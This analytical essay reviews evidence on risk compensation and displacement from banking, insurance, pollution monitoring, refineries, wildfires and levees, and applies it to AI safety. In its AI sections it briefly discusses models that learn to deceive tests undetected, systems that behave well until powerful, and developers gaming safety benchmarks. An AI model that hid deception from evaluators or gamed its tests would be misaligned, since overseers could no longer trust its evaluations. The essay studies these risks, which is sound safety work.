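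In a second test, *Tackling the Volatility Paradox* (Kubitza, 2024) measured how long the financial system remains at higher risk after one institution suffers a large loss. The average was about a month across more than 1,000 banks, insurers and other institutions from 1985 to 2017. The effects of a loss should fade sooner when money is easy to borrow, because firms can rebuild their finances quickly. If the volatility paradox holds, danger also builds up at those times.

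Kubitza found that when this period was one standard deviation shorter, the likelihood of a later banking crisis was 3.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average likelihood of 19.4%. Institutions' leverage a year later was only 0.03 standard deviations higher. The result for crises supports the paradox, but the result for borrowing, which is supposed to cause the crises, is very weak.

The link with crises also disappeared when Kubitza based the calculation on either of two standard measures of systemic risk. Kubitza attributes this to both measures rising and falling automatically with volatility. If so, a regulator who relied on them would get the most reassuring figures while danger was building. But the link also deserves less confidence because it depends on the choice of measure.

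The most direct evidence that bankers respond to lower risk comes from their loans. *The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking* (An, Harren and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices of options that pay out if a bank's shares collapse. Prices on days when the US Federal Reserve announced its interest-rate decisions showed how much investors thought the news had reduced each bank's tail risk, meaning the risk of a very large fall in its shares. The paper then examines the large business loans each bank made over the next 25 days. Such loans take weeks to process, so most of the applications had come in before the announcement. The paper also compares loans to the same borrower in the same quarter.

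When a bank's tail risk fell by one percentage point, the odds that it made a loan in the riskiest category rose by 1.5%, and the odds that it made one in the safest category fell by 1.6%. The shift came mostly from the banks whose tail risk had fallen furthest. It was stronger among banks that faced more competition and among those that rewarded executives for short-term results.

An and colleagues suggest that loans are an attractive place for banks to take extra risk because shareholders can see profits and the volume of lending, but not how risky each loan is. The researchers could see that risk only because they had confidential data that banks give to regulators. The study matches the second link of the claim about AI, that people respond to safety by taking more risk. It partly matches the third, that the added risk lies where measurement is weak. The effect is small, though, and the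 study does not show that the extra lending led to larger losses.

### Comparing borrowing with AI exposure

None of this research concerns AI, so it supports the claim about AI safety only as far as the two situations are alike. Some parts of the comparison fit better than others.

| In finance | Nearest counterpart in AI | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volatility | Test results and recorded failures | Good, as both mostly reflect ordinary recent events |
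| Borrowing | Permissions, scale and reliance on a few models | Partial |
| Capital | Money, backups and staff who can take over | Loose, as no single figure captures it |
| Value-at-risk limit | Rules and habits for granting autonomy | Loose, as they rest mostly on judgment |
| Market price | None | Missing |
| Forced sale | None | Missing |

An AI agent's permissions are the closest match to a bank's borrowing, which increases the loss from a given shock without increasing the capital that has to absorb it. An agent that can make payments of up to $100,000 can lose a hundred times as much in one mistake as an agent with a limit of $1,000, but the company that uses it has no more money to cover the loss.

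Scale is a poorer match for borrowing. A developer with ten times as many customers will probably have more failures, but it may also have ten times the revenue to pay for them, which makes it more like a bigger bank than a more indebted one. Scale resembles borrowing only if protection doesn't grow with it, for instance if the same small safety team monitors ten times the traffic, or if the harm falls on people the developer doesn't compensate.

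Reliance on a few models changes how failures are distributed over time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If they use unrelated systems, about ten will fail in an average year, and the number will be between 3 and 20 in more than 99% of years. If they all use one model and a shared flaw causes every failure, none will fail in 99% of years and all 1,000 will fail in the other 1%. The average is the same, but sharing a model makes most years look safer and the worst years much worse. The finding about risk sharing may apply here too, because safeguards that catch each company's separate mistakes but leave the shared flaw in place could persuade more companies to depend on the same model.

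The value-at-risk rule may have a counterpart in AI deployment too. Suppose a company lets its agents take unsupervised actions up to the point where it expects 10 failures a day. At a measured failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it allows 10,000 actions a day. If new tests put the rate at 1 in 2,000, it allows 20,000. But if those tests cover only familiar tasks and the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, there will be about 20 failures a day. A bank makes the same mistake when it treats a temporary calm as permanent. Few companies follow such an exact rule, but the Claude Code users who approved more actions automatically as they gained experience may have been doing something similar without calculating it.

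The rest of the loop depends on a market price. When one bank buys or sells, it moves a price that other banks use to calculate their own limits, sometimes within hours. But if one AI company gives its agents more freedom, the failure rates that other companies measure stay the same.

Slower kinds of feedback are also possible, though they seem unlikely to cause a sudden collapse. Users who stop checking an agent's work will notice fewer of its mistakes, so fewer mistakes may be recorded as supervision gets worse. Wider use also helps developers find and fix common faults, which makes the system safer in ordinary conditions but may do little about rare faults.

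AI also has no equivalent of a forced sale, in which a bank that sells in a crisis lowers the value of what other banks own. A company that takes away an agent's permissions after a failure usually makes itself safer, and other companies' agents are no more likely to fail as a result. Withdrawal can still do harm if people have lost the ability to do the work themselves. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, crises are worse when households are bad at using the capital that experts sell to them. Similarly, if many hospitals had to switch off the same scheduling system on one day, the harm would depend on how well their staff could manage without it, although one hospital switching it off would not force another to do so.

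AI has no equivalent of the prices and forced sales that make financial crises sudden and much larger than the original shock, so the effect sizes from banking can't be applied to it. A simpler danger remains, because people who base their trust in a system on its recent record will trust it more after every quiet period, whether or not it has become safer. If a severe failure has a 10% chance of happening each year, the record will still be clean after two years 81% of the time. At that rate, a company that doubled its agents' permissions after every clean year would have a 59% chance of reaching 32 times its original exposure before the first severe failure.

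The study of bank loans may therefore be a better guide to AI than the studies of crises, because the behavior it found does not depend on feedback through prices. Bankers who had reason to feel safer took slightly more risk where their shareholders could not easily see it, and competition strengthened the effect. Companies that use AI agents could look for the same pattern by checking their logs for teams that grant broader permissions after months without an incident, even when neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

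## How limits on a measured risk shift danger elsewhere

Unlike risk compensation, displacement does not require anyone to take more risk than before. A trader, plant manager or AI developer whose appetite for risk stays the same may still respond to a limit by moving danger to areas the limit does not cover, or by neglecting those areas. Total danger may then rise, fall or stay the same.

Value at risk is a simple example because it depends on how often large losses happen, not on how large they are. Suppose a bank requires each trader to keep 99% value at risk below $5 million. Each trader can then have at most a 1% chance of losing $5 million or more.

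| | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | No |
| Position B | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The bank forbids the position with the smaller expected loss and allows the one that could lose ten times as much. Positions like B are easy to find. Anyone who sells insurance against a rare disaster, for example, collects a premium almost every year and looks safe until the disaster happens.

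The result also depends on how the bank groups its positions. One trader with three independent copies of B would have a 1.5% chance of losing at least 100, which breaks the limit. Three traders with one copy each would all comply, although the bank would face the same risk.

### The best response to a value-at-risk limit

A trader may pick position B to get around the rule, but *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows that even a cautious investor with no wish to do so would leave the worst losses uncovered.

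Their investor can buy protection against any outcome, but must keep the probability of finishing below a chosen floor at or under a fixed level, such as 1%. The investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor in moderately bad outcomes, and accepts the loss in the worst outcomes, which together have the full 1% probability that the limit allows. Protection against a crash is expensive because everyone wants money in a crash, and reducing a loss doesn't help meet the limit if the investor still finishes below the floor.

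To see how large the effect might be, suppose an investor has $100 and faces a good, bad or terrible year. If the investor values equal percentage gains equally, the best plan without a limit is to divide the money among payoffs in the three types of year in proportion to their probabilities. If a rule caps the chance of finishing below $80 at 1%, the investor has to spend $12 to have $80 in a bad year, and divides the other $88 between good and terrible years.

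| | Good year (90%) | Bad year (9%) | Terrible year (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price today of $1 paid only in such a year | $0.825 | $0.15 | $0.025 |
| Final wealth without the limit | $109.10 | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| Final wealth with the limit | $105.50 | $80.00 | $38.70 |

The limit halves the investor's loss in a bad year, from $40 to $20, but slightly raises the loss in a terrible year, from $60 to $61.30. Weighted by probability, the two losses together fall by about 43%.

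Basak and Shapiro prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, a value-at-risk limit can increase the expected loss in the worst outcomes but never reduce it. In their calculations, the limit increases this loss by 1% to 10%. They also find that losses in the worst outcomes are often two to ten times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under a limit on expected losses. This second comparison measures how much protection a regulator gives up by choosing the weaker rule, not how much danger the value-at-risk limit adds.

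When markets have fallen but finishing above the floor is still possible, the investor also holds more stock than they would with no limit, hoping to get back to the floor. If many investors do this, falling markets become more volatile, which adds to the feedback between volatility and borrowing.

How much the limit adds to losses in the worst outcomes depends on how prices move. Basak and Shapiro assume prices move smoothly. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows sudden jumps and finds that the investor then buys broader protection, which reduces these extra losses. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps will fail to meet the limit.

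### Risky bonds with safe ratings

US insurance companies face a limit that is coarse in a different way. They must hold capital against each bond they own, based on its credit rating. For every $100 of bonds, an insurer needs $0.30 of capital if the rating is from AAA to A−, $0.96 if it is BBB and $16.96 if it is CCC. The insurer needs the same capital for any two bonds in the top class, even if investors consider one much riskier and demand a higher yield on it.

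Becker and Ivashina (2012), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, compared insurers with pension and mutual funds, which face no such rule. Insurers strongly preferred bonds in safer rating classes, as regulators intended, but within the top class they preferred the riskier bonds. In their summary of the research, Becker and Ivashina report that, of the newly issued bonds these three types of investor bought before the financial crisis, insurers bought 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter.

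Bonds within the top class did differ in risk. Those that cost the most to insure against default had a 6% chance of falling to a lower class over the next three months, compared with 1% for those that cost the least.

The bonds insurers favored earned no better returns and were more volatile, which suggests that insurers were not just good at spotting bargains. The preference was strongest among insurers that found the capital requirement hardest to meet, as one would expect if the rule caused it. It was also stronger among public companies with weak corporate governance, so managers' own incentives probably contributed. The preference disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned two years later.

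This evidence shows where insurers took risk, but it doesn't show that the rule made them riskier overall. Without the rule, they might have bought many more low-rated bonds. Still, the displaced risk showed up in losses, as the insurers that had favored high-yield bonds the most lost more of their stock market value in 2008.

Insurers later found another way to earn more within a rating class. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) studies their holdings of collateralized loan obligations, pools of company loans divided into slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. These holdings grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. Insurers preferred middle slices, rated Aa to Baa, to the safest ones, which the paper again attributes to the coarse capital rules.

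### Cleaner air on monitored days

A limit can also distort the measurement without moving any danger. US counties must keep particle pollution below federal limits or face penalties, including stricter rules for factories and the loss of highway funding. Many air monitors run only every sixth day, which saves money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days around 1,193 monitoring sites.

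Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when a monitor shut down for good. The gap was over 7% if the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero in places that had recently had clean air. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, because they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days.

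Zou finds little sign that polluters moved their dirtiest work to unmonitored days. When a monitor shut down, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently cut pollution on monitored days and then gone back to normal. The schedule therefore made the official record understate pollution, but it did not make the air dirtier on other days. The harm is less direct, since the misleading record may have spared some counties penalties that would have forced lasting cuts.

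More frequent checks narrowed the gap. At sites where monitors ran every third day, it was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too.

Pollution monitors sometimes stop collecting data when high readings are likely. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that people suspected officials had switched off during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The monitor collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The researchers tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

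### Rewarding one task among several

People can also shift danger by working harder on what is measured. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort, a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others. The best bonus may then be small or zero, even though the employer can measure that task perfectly well.

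For example, suppose a plant manager divides effort between preventing injuries (*m*), which the company can count, and preventing explosions (*u*), which are too rare to count. The manager cares about both and gets satisfaction worth 3 from each unit of effort, plus a bonus of *b* for each unit spent on injuries. The cost of effort to the manager is

(*m*² + *u*² + *mu*)/2.

The *mu* term makes each task more tiring the more the manager does of the other. With no bonus, the manager does best by putting 2 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 1.5, effort on preventing injuries rises to 4 and effort on preventing explosions falls to 1. Total effort rises from 4 units to 5, but the plant is less safe if a unit of effort on explosions prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit on injuries.

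The result reverses if work on one task helps with the other, for instance because a well-maintained plant has fewer accidents of every type. If the *mu* term is negative, the manager puts 6 units into each task without the bonus. With the bonus, the manager puts 8 into preventing injuries and 7 into preventing explosions. A bonus on one type of safety is therefore harmful only if the types compete for time, money or attention.

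### Injury rates at Texas City

Personal safety and process safety competed at BP's oil refinery in Texas City. Engineers use "personal safety" to cover accidents such as falls, and "process safety" to mean keeping flammable and toxic materials under control. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

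The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concludes that BP measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula did include the share of process safety tasks that staff completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety said it had fallen since the measure was removed from the formula. Over the same period, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year.

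Consultants surveyed 1,080 refinery employees in late 2004 and found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The consultants also noted that injuries counted for or against the managers in charge at the time, whereas the consequences of poor maintenance might appear only under their successors. BP's executives considered intervening at the refinery but did not, because its injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

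Even watching the tower closely would have given some warning. Liquid had risen above the level gauge's range in more than three quarters of startups in the previous five years. Nobody reported these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence" that it was dealing with the risk of a major accident. The panel found serious weaknesses at every refinery and noted that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates.

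BP tracked some measures of process safety, which were better information than its injury rates, but according to the panel it apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. Figures for individual refineries were also averaged together as reports moved up the company, so a satisfactory group average could hide a dangerous site. A second measure is of little use if nobody with authority looks at it or acts on it.

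Injury rates were only part of the cause. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 workers had died at the site, so it was dangerous long before the bonus formula changed. BP's refining executives had also ordered a 25% cut in spending for 2005, and the refinery's leader won back less than half of it. The fall in completed tasks is the most direct evidence that rewards moved effort away from process safety, but it comes from one refinery at a time when money was short.

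The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), relied on much the same measure. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. A Chemical Safety Board investigator said OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced attention to rarer but catastrophic accidents.

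### When a safety case builds confidence

A safety case should guard against this mistake because its writers have to justify their confidence, but it can still go wrong if they already believe the conclusion.

In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane, and that careful work would have revealed them. The people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The finished document then gave everyone another reason to believe the aircraft was safe.

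Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who served on the Baker Panel, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this error because authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a bad one is no argument against good ones. Haddon-Cave agreed, and recommended keeping safety cases but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which authors search for specific reasons why their argument might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one. This answers much of Leveson's objection if they search in earnest. Outsiders can also challenge the assumptions in a written argument, which they cannot do with an injury rate. But one badly prepared case cannot show whether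 safety cases do more harm than good in general. That would require comparing similar systems with and without them.

Evidence in a safety case can also come from the wrong setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of Boeing, which added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year. Using tests of a chatbot as evidence that an AI agent is safe would be a similar mistake.

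*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases for AI do a different job from risk models. A risk model maps the ways a hazard could lead to harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. A safety case doesn't have to do either, so it may cover every question its writers thought of and still omit the most dangerous scenario. Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases.

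### Safety scores that follow capability

AI developers can improve some safety scores without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how closely safety scores follow general capability. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, which gave each model one capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

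They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking, with 100% for a perfect match. Two of the benchmarks were common measures of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

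| | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%, so MT-Bench tracked general capability at least as well as a typical capability test did. A developer could therefore raise its alignment score by training a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

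This is less damning than it sounds for the two benchmarks in the table, because both measure how much people like a model's answers, and people like competent answers. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant, since a more capable model may make fewer accidental mistakes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a malicious person could do more harm with such a model. The paper shows that safetywashing is possible, but not how often companies do it or whether it draws effort away from other safety work. The models it studied, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now long out of date.

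Later work has produced safety tests that a developer can't pass just by making a model larger. In 2025, several of the same researchers released MASK, which compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest. A good score on such a test is therefore better evidence that the developer worked on honesty, at least until developers start to train for the test.

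MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive without getting caught. The essay, by a former ExxonMobil engineer who wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, borrows a distinction from refineries. An evident failure, like a flat tire, shows up in normal use, while a hidden failure, like a flat spare tire, shows up only in an emergency. Training a model to pass the tests could turn an evident failure into a hidden one, which would shift the danger within the model. The essay argues for this but gives no measurements.

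### Which AI scores are binding

A score can shift danger elsewhere only if a bad result would force someone to change what they do. In Zou's study, the pollution gap disappeared where the air was well within the limit. Insurers that easily met their capital requirements were less drawn to risky bonds. Similarly, an AI developer has little reason to work around a safety score if a bad result has no consequences for it.

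Most published AI benchmarks are therefore unlikely to shift much danger elsewhere. A low place on a public leaderboard may lose a company some customers, but it doesn't stop a release. The capability thresholds in frontier safety policies are more likely to shift danger, because a developer whose model reaches one has promised to add safeguards before going further. The internal tests that have led companies to hold models back are also more likely to shift it.

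Even these limits differ from an insurer's capital requirement, because the company often wrote them itself. An insurer cannot change the capital rules, but a developer may find it easier to loosen its own threshold than to work around it. Danger would then increase openly rather than shift elsewhere. As governments turn voluntary thresholds into law, developers will lose this option and have more reason to look for gaps in what the thresholds cover.

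Thresholds based on capability scores leave some gaps. Touzet and colleagues point out that these scores are inputs to an estimate of risk and leave out who might misuse a model, against whom and how. For example, a model might score just below a threshold on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the developer might later connect it to web search and laboratory software. The risk may rise a great deal, but the official score will stay the same until someone repeats the test with those tools.

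Limits on failure rates have the same weakness as value at risk. Suppose a company releases an AI agent only if it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. One agent fails on 2 in 1,000, and each failure costs $100, so the expected loss is $0.20 per task. Another fails on 1 in 2,000 but has access to the company's main database, and each failure costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $50 per task. The company would reject the first agent and release the second.

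Becker and Ivashina could detect displacement because bond yields gave them a second measure of risk that the capital rules did not use. Zou used satellite data in the same way. The equivalent for AI would be a second test of the same danger, one that plays no part in release decisions and that developers do not train against. If models keep passing the official test while their results on the independent one get worse, danger is probably moving to where the official test cannot detect it. If results on both tests improve, the limit is probably working.

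## Whether preventing small failures makes later failures larger

Safety measures could also move danger into the future. If they prevent failures while AI systems are fairly weak, the first serious failure may come when the systems can do far more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state this worry as a formal argument in *AI Safety*, where they compare safety work to giving chalk to a climber who is bound to fall.

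### The argument from the doomed climber

The climber is four feet up, where a fall would only break a few bones. Chalk could get her high enough for the fall to kill her, so an onlooker who is certain that she will fall should refuse to give her any. The AI version has four premises:

1. AI will cause a serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
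3. If people add safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't add safety measures. The three philosophers call this conclusion counterintuitive and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments from the argument, because sterilization doesn't obviously help the instruments become more dangerous.

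The paper considers three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. First, safety measures can only be so reliable, because they depend on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Third, even if AI helps to make AI safer, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a disaster.

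Mitigators reject the second premise because people can limit the damage from a failure, as a net limits the harm from a climber's fall. The paper replies that mitigation faces the same obstacles and that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows faster and faster over time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years passed, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but one that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. The paper concedes that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab, so she might be safer even though she climbs higher.

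Holists accept that the first failure will be worse but want to judge the whole course of events. Some hope that people will learn more from a larger first failure. The paper argues that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. Other holists expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a catastrophe. The paper considers this expectation too speculative to rely on.

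A third group of holists would prevent small disasters even if a large one is coming anyway. The paper gives an example that supports them, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that one should save the village, but reply that AI may be different. A small AI disaster could lead people to take precautions against a larger one, and an AI industry that seems safe may attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner.

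### The first failure and the total harm

The village example suggests that the argument's main weakness is comparing first failures rather than total harm. Suppose AI gets steadily more powerful for 20 years, so that a failure in year 1 does 1 unit of harm, a failure in year 2 does 2 units, and so on. Suppose also that safety measures cut the chance of a failure each year from 50% to 10%.

| | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
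|---|---|---|
| Average harm from the first failure, if there is one | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 2 |
| Total expected harm | 105 | 21 |

With the safety measures, the first failure is more than three times as harmful, but total harm falls by 80% and there is a 12% chance that no failure happens. The measures would cancel this reduction in harm only if they made AI's capacity for harm grow five times as fast.

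The argument is much stronger if a failure stops or reverses progress. If the first failure ended AI development for good, expected harm would be 2.0 without the safety measures and 6.4 with them. If each failure instead returned AI to its power in year 1 and development started again, harm would average 1 unit a year over the long run, with or without the measures. If failures still reset AI's power in this way but harm grew with the square of the years since the last failure, the average would be 3 units a year without the measures and 19 with them. The paper's reply about repeated climbs in power therefore holds only if each climb starts again from a low level, because a failure that leaves AI as powerful as before only adds harm.

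Whether a failure is certain depends on how long a period is considered. If the best achievable safety leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% over 50 years and 95% over 3,000 years. If safety keeps improving, a disaster may never happen. For example, if the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 81%.

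The second premise is that the damage from a failure grows with a system's capability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found three speakers who argued for this. The premise is plausible on average, but a weak system that controls a power grid could do more harm than a stronger one that only answers questions.

Like the commenter on Trammell's essay, a reader on the forum LessWrong noted that developers seemed to be rushing ahead anyway. Another reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, which is the measure some safety advocates most want. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise doesn't apply to it.

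### Accidents as warnings

The strongest reason to think an early failure would stop the development of more powerful AI is that it might frighten people into acting. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI companies from building a more powerful system, which gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research.

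They acknowledge that most accidents wouldn't have this effect. Small accidents are unlikely to lead to a ban, and large ones, which are more persuasive, are less likely to happen. The accident must also be clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on human error or an easily fixed flaw. They think a near miss might be enough, and they recommend "accident leveraging", or working to turn accidents into support for a ban. They add that someone who takes this seriously may prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring a license before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

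The harm from losing a warning is hard to estimate. Suppose that preventing an accident saves 100,000 lives, and that a ban would reduce the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save 800 million lives on average. Preventing the accident would then lead to more deaths than it averts if the accident would have raised the chance of a ban by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can estimate such a small change, or even be sure that a disaster would make a good policy more likely. Such a guess could be used to justify tolerating almost any disaster, so the argument is a poor basis for decisions.

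Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies that profit from AI could describe a fatal accident as a technical glitch, and by the time a disaster is too big to explain away, it may be too late to control the technology. There may be no warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough to act. People who did nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they used it to argue for a ban.

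Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to put more effort into responding to the accidents that happen anyway. This proposal is much easier to accept, and it doesn't conflict with preventing as many accidents as possible.

### Forest fires and the selection effect

Firefighters have faced a version of this problem for decades. They can put out most mild fires but few of the most intense ones, so the fires that spread are mostly severe. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) studied this effect by simulating forest fires. They repeated each fire under the same weather with different amounts of firefighting.

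| | No firefighting | Maximum firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Yearly growth in burned area as the climate gets drier | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Time for burned area to double | 39 years | 14 years |

With maximum firefighting, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity rose by as much as it would over 102 years of climate change without firefighting. The concentration of burned area in large fires is realistic, since the largest 1% of US fires account for 98% of the area burned.

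Maximum firefighting still reduced the area burned, although burned area then grew faster from its lower starting point, so these results don't mean that firefighting increased the total damage. The average fire became more severe mainly because most of the mild ones were missing. This selection effect doesn't require anyone to change their behavior. Similarly, if a hospital starts treating minor illnesses at home, the patients on its wards will be sicker on average, although nobody's health has got worse.

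Firefighting can also make later fires worse by leaving dead wood and brush that a mild fire would have burned. Kreider and colleagues left this out of the comparison by simulating each fire independently of earlier ones, so their results probably understate the full effect of firefighting. When they varied the amount of fuel separately, 102 years of accumulation raised average severity as much as maximum firefighting did.

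The selection effect also depends on which fires crews target. In one version of the model, crews let mild fires spread and focused on more intense ones, as far as they could control them. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was then 15% to 17% lower than with no firefighting. Kreider and colleagues warn that this approach isn't always safe or practical, particularly near buildings.

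Putting out small fires doesn't always leave large ones dominant. In the model of Mediterranean landscapes in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active firefighting reduced the total burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires also burned less area.

AI guardrails probably have a selection effect too. If a filter stops amateurs but not experts, experts will cause most of the remaining incidents, and the average incident will be more severe. This could happen even if the filter prevented a great deal of harm and nobody changed how they used AI. A rise in average severity is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has backfired, unless total harm has also risen.

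### Building behind levees

Levees, the embankments that keep rivers off nearby land, have a similar selection effect because they stop small floods but not the largest ones. They can also increase exposure by encouraging people to build on the protected land. In an invented town, a small flood costs $10 million and comes once in 10 years on average, while a large flood costs $100 million and comes once in 100 years. A new levee stops only the small floods.

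| | No levee | Levee, same town | Levee, town doubles | Levee, town triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a flood | $18 million | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Expected cost per year | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The levee halves the expected yearly cost of flooding, but it makes the average flood more than five times as costly, even if nobody moves in. If the town then doubles in size, the expected yearly cost returns to its original level, which is a full offset. If the town triples, the cost rises to one and a half times that level, an offset of 200%. Even with a full offset, each building has half its original risk, and some newcomers may have moved from more dangerous places.

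*Sociohydrology* reports that the geographer Gilbert White criticized American reliance on levees as early as the 1940s. It gives the later example of New Orleans, which kept raising its levees as it grew and eventually suffered a catastrophic flood. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* describes a smaller case in Bangladesh, where new levees around the village of Char Jabbar in 1964 encouraged many people to settle there. In 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and the flooding killed about 6,000 people. But the same cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people in the wider region, so some of the settlers might have died even if they had lived elsewhere.

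Broader studies find that building often speeds up behind levees, but not everywhere. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of US levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the protected land than in the surrounding county, though in some counties it slowed. The effect seems to have reversed over time, which the researchers attribute to better regulation.

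In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) studied levees built after the US Flood Control Act of 1936, comparing neighborhoods just inside and outside the protected areas over several decades. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density went up or down depending on the method of analysis. The study therefore gives clear evidence that people valued the protection and only weak evidence that more of them moved in.

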